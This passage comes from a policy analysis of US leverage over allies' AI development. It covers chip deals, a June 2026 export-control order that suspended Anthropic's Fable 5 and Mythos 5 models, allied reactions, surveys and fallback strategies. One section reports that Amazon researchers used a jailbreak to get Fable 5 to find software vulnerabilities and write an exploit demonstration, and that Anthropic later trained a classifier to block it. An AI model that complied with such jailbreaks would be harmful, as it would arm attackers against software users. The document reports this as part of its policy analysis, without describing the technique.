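Supporters of conditional access can point to real results. American pressure ended G42's reliance on Chinese hardware and helped produce a compliance system for its American chips, which matters if the danger is model theft or diverted computing power. The Commerce Department defends the Gulf agreements as promoting secure exports of American technology. Even Saif Khan, who criticised the March draft as too broad, told Alper and Nellis that it could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers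 more secure.

Critics object to mixing security with other aims. After the UAE received its new status, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran did not prove that the country could keep a data centre secure. The objection applies more strongly to allies. If investment or help in a war can earn an exemption from a security rule, an ally told to stop a training run on safety grounds will wonder what it could offer to make the danger acceptable.

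Others think that bargaining with chip supply weakens US leverage over partners. Tom's Hardware argues that loyal customers who must pay extra, under rules that may change at any time, have an incentive to find another supplier, though it concedes that they don't yet have a clear alternative to Nvidia for training new models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that American policy has been too erratic for allies to plan around, that better algorithms make having the best chips less important, and that the growth of sovereign AI projects reflects partners' doubts about relying on the United States.

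The critics are more convincing about the long term than about the next few years. Partners that complained about American terms mostly kept buying American chips. But a threat to stop a training run would depend on trust as well as market share, and bargaining for money or ownership reduces that trust. Chatham House would prefer that the United States and its partners agree on shared limits on training compute and on access to powerful models. An ally that had helped set such a limit would find it harder to dismiss it as an American trade tactic.

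## The June 2026 order against two American AI models

The US government had backed away from new restrictions on close allies in the chip disputes, but in June 2026 it imposed one without any public threat. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning, although the order concerned an American product rather than an ally's training run.

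### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack.

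At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It also threatened criminal penalties, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, though its older models stayed available.

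Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Export controls on Fable 5 remained in place. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July.

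### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about Chinese access to the model.

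*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that the order was a last resort.

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the letter arrived, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It added that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce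 the one demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and its tests covered only the technique in the report, not what a more determined attacker might have done. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI has tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and considers both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists either never shared the alarm behind the letter or soon stopped sharing it.

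### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It would also have had to identify foreign users in the United States, such as a Canadian programmer working in Seattle, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off all users. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses using the models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

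A cutoff aimed at one allied laboratory would not have this problem, because an American provider could close the laboratory's accounts without affecting other customers. The laboratory's staff might still gain access through personal accounts or resellers, but the attempt would do Washington much less harm than the June order did.

### Whether answering a query is an export

When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server that Anthropic controls and only the answer travels to France. The weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

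- The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.
- Any use of the model from abroad might count as an export. This is the broadest claim and the hardest to square with past practice.

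The Commerce Department took the broadest position, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no source code or technology, and those opinions were still on its website. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern.

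Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress attached to that power. The second was the rule on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

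The second ground matters for an allied developer because BIS would need some link to a restricted use or user to block a laboratory's chips by letter. In June, BIS treated the possibility that Chinese or Russian intelligence might exploit a model as enough reason to cut off British hospitals and Japanese banks. It could make much the same argument about a powerful model that an ally had not yet trained, if it doubted that the laboratory could keep the model from being stolen.

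Anthropic obeyed the order at once while disputing the reasons for it. A customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court could settle whether the order was lawful. A doubtful legal basis is therefore little protection against a short cutoff, because the supplier complies first and any ruling comes later.

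### What an ally could infer about Washington's willingness to act

Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. A letter can take effect before other departments or foreign governments hear of it, so allies might take less reassurance from the chip disputes, where proposals for new restrictions stalled as those departments and governments objected.

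Stated policy gave no indication of the export-control order either. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing just ten days before it used export controls to impose a licence.

The first letter exempted no ally. The first exemption, on 26 June, went to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. It allowed a French engineer at one of those organisations to use Mythos 5, but not a French power company. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to the model. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber defences.

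Washington left Britain and Japan out of the exemption but made no demand of either in June, so neither could have avoided the cutoff by acting differently. In the earlier model, this raises both p, the chance of a cutoff after defiance, and q, the chance of a cutoff despite compliance. Suppose the episode moves an ally's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.6 and of q from 0.1 to 0.3. If C, the loss from a cutoff, is 40, the left-hand side, (p − q)C, falls from 16 to 12. The ally would still give up a run worth 10, but the margin shrinks from 6 to 2, even though the ally now thinks Washington is more likely to punish defiance.

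The order also had substantial downsides at home, which the government tolerated for 18 days. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using the recalled model. The company had filed confidentially to go public, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals asked for the controls to end.

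The order is weaker evidence of resolve than Baldwin's argument that costly sanctions are persuasive would suggest, for two reasons. First, officials may not have expected the full cost, because their letter left American citizens in the United States free to use the models. Second, the administration was already fighting Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Officials who welcome a company's losses give up little by causing them. They might be more careful with a chipmaker they regarded as a partner.

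The cutoff was also more certain to achieve its immediate aim. If that aim in June was to stop foreigners using the models, the chance of success, s in the earlier test, was close to 1. With the same values for V and R as before, Washington could justify a cost, K, of up to 35, compared with 11 for blocking shipments to a laboratory that already has most of its chips. An administration willing to switch off a model might therefore still hesitate to block a shipment.

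The longer-term damage is harder to measure. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with the 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when he was acting Commerce Secretary. The leaks led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and Kerry writes that the distrust lasted even after the Obama administration changed its policies. He thinks the June order damaged the current administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. If future officials come to agree, they will assign K a higher value.

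### Weak resolve or a demand that was met

The reversal can be read as a retreat. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the government's approach as volatile, and CEPA, a think tank, calls the lifting of the ban an attempt to defuse the drama. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

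The order can also be read as successful coercion. Officials had told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to the 30 June letter, as quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, and computing power for their tests.

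According to Sacks, the government originally demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic fixed it. That favours the second reading. But the concession was small compared with losing a flagship product, some of the cooperation predated the dispute, and Anthropic still denied that the flaw had been serious. Axios said it was unclear exactly how the company had resolved the government's concerns. Washington probably got a real but modest concession and settled for it sooner because of domestic pressure.

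The lesson an ally draws depends on why it thinks the controls ended. If Anthropic's concessions ended them, Washington showed that it will lift a penalty already in force when the target complies. Pauly expects such promises to be especially hard to believe, so keeping one adds some credibility, even though Lutnick had reserved the right to change his mind. If the pressure at home ended the controls, an ally may decide to wait out any future cutoff. The earlier example put the ally's losses at 2 a month, or about 1.2 over 18 days. A laboratory that expects its chips to take months to arrive would hardly notice an 18-day delay.

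Other American developers seem to have taken the order seriously. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI might have agreed without the order, and it described the arrangement as a short-term step. But Kessler made the connection himself in July, saying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. However, all of these companies are subject to American law, and no foreign government backed them.

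### What an allied laboratory loses without American models

The order withdrew finished models from customers but did not restrict anyone's chips, so it would have slowed an allied laboratory only to the extent that its staff relied on Fable 5 in their work.

The June order offers little evidence of how much users depended on the models, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. One developer, writing in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described a software project that stopped "in its tracks" because Anthropic's previous models were much less accurate at it. Legion LegalTech's complaint called Fable 5 "integral" to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). That is a strong claim about such a new product, and it was made in a lawsuit. Neither case involved an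 AI laboratory. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its American competitors, so a threat meant to hurt an ally's research would have to cover all of them.

The effect would depend on timing and on how much worse the replacements were. Suppose a laboratory spends six months preparing a run, mostly writing code and assembling data, and three months training the model. If it loses American models at the start and preparation takes 50% longer with the best replacement, the project takes twelve months instead of nine. If preparation takes only 10% longer, the delay is about 18 days. Losing access after training has begun would cause almost no delay, unless the laboratory was using an American model to grade its own model's answers, in which case it would have to switch graders or pause that stage.

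Many national projects don't start from American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most countries adapt open-weight models to their own data. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think, both built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These developers could keep working on their current models even if they lost access to every American one. They are partly exposed to Beijing instead. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on a Peterson Institute analysis, warn that China could restrict its companies' future models too.

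The order came closest to affecting AI development in its treatment of employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the company's new models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they write that such a ban locks out most engineers at American laboratories. They base this on the fact that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

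At an American company's laboratory in an allied country, by contrast, most of the staff may legally count as foreigners. If Google received a letter with the same wording about a model still in development, British researchers at Google DeepMind in London would need a licence to keep working on it. The US government could halt much of the work at the strongest AI laboratory in any allied country within a day, without blocking any chips. Mistral in France has no American parent, so such a letter could not restrict its researchers.

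## How allied governments judge the threat and respond

No allied government has published an estimate of the chance that Washington would cut off its supply of chips. Ministers' statements are the most direct evidence of how governments judge that risk, but they are usually meant to influence Washington or the ministers' own voters. Anonymous poll respondents have less reason to posture, though few of them will advise a government in a crisis. Spending is harder to fake, but governments had reasons to fund data centres and national AI companies long before they feared a cutoff.

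### What ministers and officials have said

Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies in the middle tier of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule were among its critics. The European Commission protested that EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Just before the rule came out, Matthew Eitel of CEPA had predicted European complaints and suggested that the EU might respond with an untested law against economic coercion. BIS abandoned the rule before the EU used that law. The governments that complained wanted to buy more American chips, so their anger partly reflected their dependence on those chips.

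Reactions to the June 2026 order were sharper. Five days after the order, G7 leaders met technology executives at Évian in France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington suddenly cut off access, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify", Chan reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans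 seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

Macron was also bargaining. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he planned to use the summit to push for European access to the best models, and a buyer who wants better terms has good reason to talk about leaving. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a gentler line, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and saying that both sides would gain if Europe used the best models. The Commission had something to lose from an open quarrel, because the EU was then preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

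French politicians had less reason for restraint, with a presidential election due in 2027. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* quotes party leaders from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the far right, who agreed that France or Europe needed more AI of its own. Candidates can promise this easily, but serving ministers took the same view. Rennolds (2026), in *Wake-up call*, reports that Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, called for more investment. The AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told RTL in *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence. A French president who cancelled a national training run at Washington's request would have few defenders at home.

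These politicians mostly feared q, the chance of a cutoff despite compliance, since Washington had demanded nothing of them. Earlier disputes had already encouraged that fear. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* links European talk of a "kill switch" to the American cutoff of intelligence and weapons to Ukraine. The French think tank Ifri (2026) lists export-control threats among the tools the Trump administration has used against EU digital rules. The law professor Christakis argues that the June order was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about Washington's motives, but European politicians had adopted the phrase within hours, and credibility depends on what they believe.

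Governments also tried to negotiate access. At the G7, several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, which would give foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models. The summit ended without an agreement, and Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. By September a trusted-partner programme offered companies early access to new models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about it outside the administration. Allies can hardly rely on the programme if they don't know its terms.

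Britain reacted much more quietly to a later restriction. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, until American officials had reviewed them. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute. British officials played down the impact, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and the institute's director pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that Washington had reversed the request by 11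 October.

British officials may have thought the matter minor, or feared that they would lose their remaining access if they complained publicly. The episode could weaken a later American demand about a training run, because Washington had shown it was willing to interrupt joint testing, one of the few ways it could convince an ally that a planned model was dangerous.

### What surveys have measured

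Many Europeans think a cutoff is possible. In a survey by the polling firms SWG and Polling Europe, 86 per cent of respondents called sudden American restrictions on digital services "likely" and not something to rule out, according to bb.lv's *Can Trump Disconnect the Internet for Europe?* (2026). Fewer, 59 per cent, thought the risk was already real and concrete. The higher figure may include people who consider a cutoff possible but improbable. Luna (2026) reported in *The urgent need for Europe* that 55 per cent in the same research gave priority to investing in AI to avoid depending on other countries. The pollsters presented these results in March 2026, three months before the order against Anthropic.

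General distrust of the United States was also high that month. Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) describes an online poll of 6,698 people in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, with quotas for age, gender, region and similar traits. On average, 36 per cent considered the United States a threat to Europe, compared with 29 per cent for China, according to bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026). Respondents could have been thinking of tariffs or Greenland, so the result is only loosely related to chips.

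People are less sure what to do about it. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports that most respondents to a YouGov poll liked the idea of European alternatives but disagreed about whether the change was realistic. YouGov surveyed just over 1,000 people in each of the EU's five most populous countries, according to *Digital sovereignty*. Euronews (2026) found that willingness to pay more for a European provider varies widely between countries.

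The closest survey evidence on denial comes from the German digital association Bitkom, which asked companies in 2025 how long they could survive without technology and services from the United States. The average answer was 12 months, according to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*, and only 4 per cent thought they could manage permanently without such imports. The share of companies describing themselves as highly dependent on the United States had risen from 41 to 51 per cent since January of that year. The survival estimates are managers' guesses about an event none of them has experienced, and a complete technology cutoff would be far harsher than a ban on chips for one laboratory. Still, they suggest that C, the loss from a cutoff, would be very large if Washington were willing to impose a complete one.

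When Bitkom surveyed 603 companies in 2026, almost two-thirds of those using cloud computing felt that American policy forced them to rethink their plans, up from half the year before, Reuters reported. Nearly 40 per cent would accept a worse service to keep their data processing in Germany, up from 27 per cent. But in ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty*, a September 2025 survey of about 1,100 German companies, respondents reported depending more on non-European suppliers for software and generative AI than in 2021 or 2024.

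The nearest evidence on officials' views concerns nuclear weapons. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy experts and officials from 16 European NATO members completed an anonymous survey. About a fifth were serving in government and another 31 per cent had done so before. Respondents rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), first without any scenario and then in four hypothetical situations.

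| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| No scenario | 1.88 |
| The country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The US will not defend it unless it spends more on defence | 2.18 |
| The US will not defend it, or withdraws its troops, whatever it does | 2.35 |

Support rose by 0.30 when the country could avoid abandonment by complying and by 0.47 when it could not. This fits the theory that a threat needs an assurance, because respondents were less inclined to seek independence when they had another way to stay safe. Even in the worst situation, average support stayed below the neutral score of 3. Nearly half of respondents named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not pursuing nuclear weapons, so they had reason to react more strongly than they did.

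The sample was small and did not represent European officials as a whole, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in the bomb to discourage Washington from leaving. In the scenario, Washington also demanded more defence spending, so it was asking allies to build something rather than give something up. The political scientist Victor Cha found a similar pattern in South Korea. In 2024, 53 per cent of the South Korean elites he surveyed opposed nuclear weapons, but a majority would support them if a president with an "America First" policy that denigrated allies returned to the White House. Allies would probably develop their own AI more readily than their own bomb, since no treaty forbids it and companies can sell it.

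No published survey or simulation exercise appears to have asked allied officials what they would do if Washington threatened their chip supply over a training run.

### What governments are paying for

A government that feared a cutoff would do things that make little sense as industrial policy. It might store spare chips, keep copies of models it did not yet need, or replace a good foreign service with a weaker domestic one. There is some evidence of such replacement. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved public-sector systems off Microsoft. The European Parliament has replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, though it gave data collection as the reason.

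No allied government is publicly known to be stockpiling AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so leaving even 50,000 chips idle would tie up about $2 billion in hardware that newer chips would soon outperform. An ally does better to use its chips, which it would still have if deliveries stopped. Ordinary purchases therefore protect a country against a cutoff even if it didn't buy the chips for that purpose.

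Europe's largest plans are motivated by both fear of dependence and older industrial aims. The European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, so the order cannot have prompted it. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years and estimates total investment, including chips and software, at €422 billion over a decade. It has not settled who will pay. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European under American pressure.

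The EU's InvestAI programme also aims to raise €200 billion, part of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. If the chips were as fast as Mistral's and ran at the same 35 per cent utilisation, one gigafactory could do about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4, but only about an eighth of what a frontier run would need by now if the earlier trend has held. Europe would have to import the chips, and a threat to block them would be strongest after governments had committed money to the buildings but before the chips arrived.

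Much of the money for data centres in France is private and foreign. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan by the Japanese company SoftBank to spend up to €75 billion on data centres there. France would gain computing capacity that no American company operates, but it would still need chips, most likely American ones.

Britain's spending has produced more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (21 × 10^18 operations a second) within a year of the government publishing a plan in January 2025. At 35 per cent utilisation, all of this capacity could perform about 5.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly a ninth of the estimated total used to train Grok 4. A further £750 million supercomputer will not arrive until 2030. In April 2026 the government began investing through a £500 million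 fund for domestic AI companies, and British firms are training a national open-weight model on a public supercomputer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that official documents do not claim any of this will put Britain at the frontier.

Canada announced a plan in early June, before the order, to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and has agreed to invest in Cohere. South Korea's six-month chip leases will help its national teams train models but leave no permanent reserve. Japan comes closest to a deliberate hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its approach as "selective fallback", meaning it pays for domestic models and computing it could use if foreign supplies failed, while remaining part of the global supply chain.

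These programmes reduce dependence on American cloud companies more than on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's conclusion that a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That shift still helps a laboratory in the middle of a training run, because Washington could no longer halt the run by having a cloud account closed.

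### Why Europe built Galileo

American allies have already built their own version of one American service, satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In 2002 EU governments approved their own system, Galileo, even though European countries could use GPS for free.

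American officials objected to Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with a new military signal for GPS. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed on a change to the European signals, and the project continued. Washington has had much the same result in disputes over chips, obtaining changes but not cancellations. After a plan to share the cost with private companies collapsed in 2007, the EU paid for Galileo with public money. The system began offering services in December 2016.

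Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility that the US would deny access to GPS was enough to make Europe build Galileo, since no promise of access is ever fully credible. European governments also wanted work for their space industry and a share of the market for navigation equipment. But investors had little reason to pay for a second signal when GPS was free, and the EU's decision to continue without them suggests that governments valued independence for its own sake.

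Allies would find it harder to build an alternative in AI than in satellite navigation, for two reasons. Galileo was still useful even though it took 14 years from approval to first services, but a laboratory that took 14 years to reach today's AI frontier would have a model that was long obsolete. Europe also had its own satellite makers and rockets, whereas a European frontier laboratory would need American-designed chips while it tried to become independent. Allies may want an alternative just as much, but Washington has a better chance of obstructing it.

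### A strategy that does without frontier training

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier training. They recommend several layers of protection instead:

- Governments should negotiate standing guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access fails.
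- Important organisations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They should store its weights at home and regularly practise switching to it.
- Governments should own or control enough computing to run such models for hospitals, power grids and other essential services. This would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, far less than frontier training.
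- Small countries should pool their computing, and all of them should train AI specialists and keep up basic cyber security.

In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which allies could use as a fallback. If American pressure extended to allies, Washington could influence both a country's main supplier and its fallback. Storing the weights domestically is safer than relying on access through a cloud service, but the country also needs chips to run them. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 chips for that model.

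Woodward and Rogoyski answer several objections. One is that controls on models are futile because capable open-weight models spread anyway, as encryption software did in the 1990s. They reply that controls may fail slowly, and that a country could suffer real harm during months or years without the best models. Another is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, so an older model would be good enough. They would welcome that but think it unwise to plan on it, since British government tests recorded a sixfold improvement in 18 months. A third is that the June order was an aberration. They reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. This reply is weaker than the others because the order was a single case and lasted only 18 days.

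Other researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own models or secure access to foreign ones. In statements collected in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen doubted that new European developers could find enough data centres or electricity.

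A country that followed Woodward and Rogoyski's advice completely would have no frontier run for Washington to stop. But their fallback would also help a country with a frontier laboratory resist a threat. In the original example, the ally would lose 40 from a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff covers both chips and American models, and half of the loss would fall on hospitals, banks and the armed forces. If stored models and domestic computing reduced that half from 20 to 4, C would fall to 24, as in the earlier stockpile example, and the ally would continue its run.

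### Whether a frightened ally stops or builds

Allied governments plainly believe that Washington could cut them off. That belief can make them less willing to stop a training run, because a country that expects to lose American models has more reason to build its own. In the earlier illustration, the June order left (p − q) × C at 12, still above the run's value of 10. If the ally now values the run at 13, because the resulting model would also protect it against another cutoff, it continues, even though its officials may expect Washington to carry out the threat.

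Washington has the advantage for the next few years, because Europe's new data centres are five to seven years away, Britain's next large supercomputer is due in 2030, and German companies think they could last only about a year without American technology. A threatened government might therefore give way now and build faster afterwards, as American officials suspected South Korea of doing after it cancelled its plutonium plant. Such a pause would help Washington if it needed a year to improve testing or security, but it would not limit what the ally could train for long.

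An allied government's response could depend on the terms of the demand. Respondents in the NATO survey wanted independence less when compliance offered a way to stay safe. Macron attacked an order that favoured Americans, but he accepted that frontier models were dangerous. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said after the G7 lunch that the participants agreed "we need something" on AI governance. An allied leader who had said such things in public could more easily accept a training limit that also bound American companies than one that applied only to a domestic laboratory.
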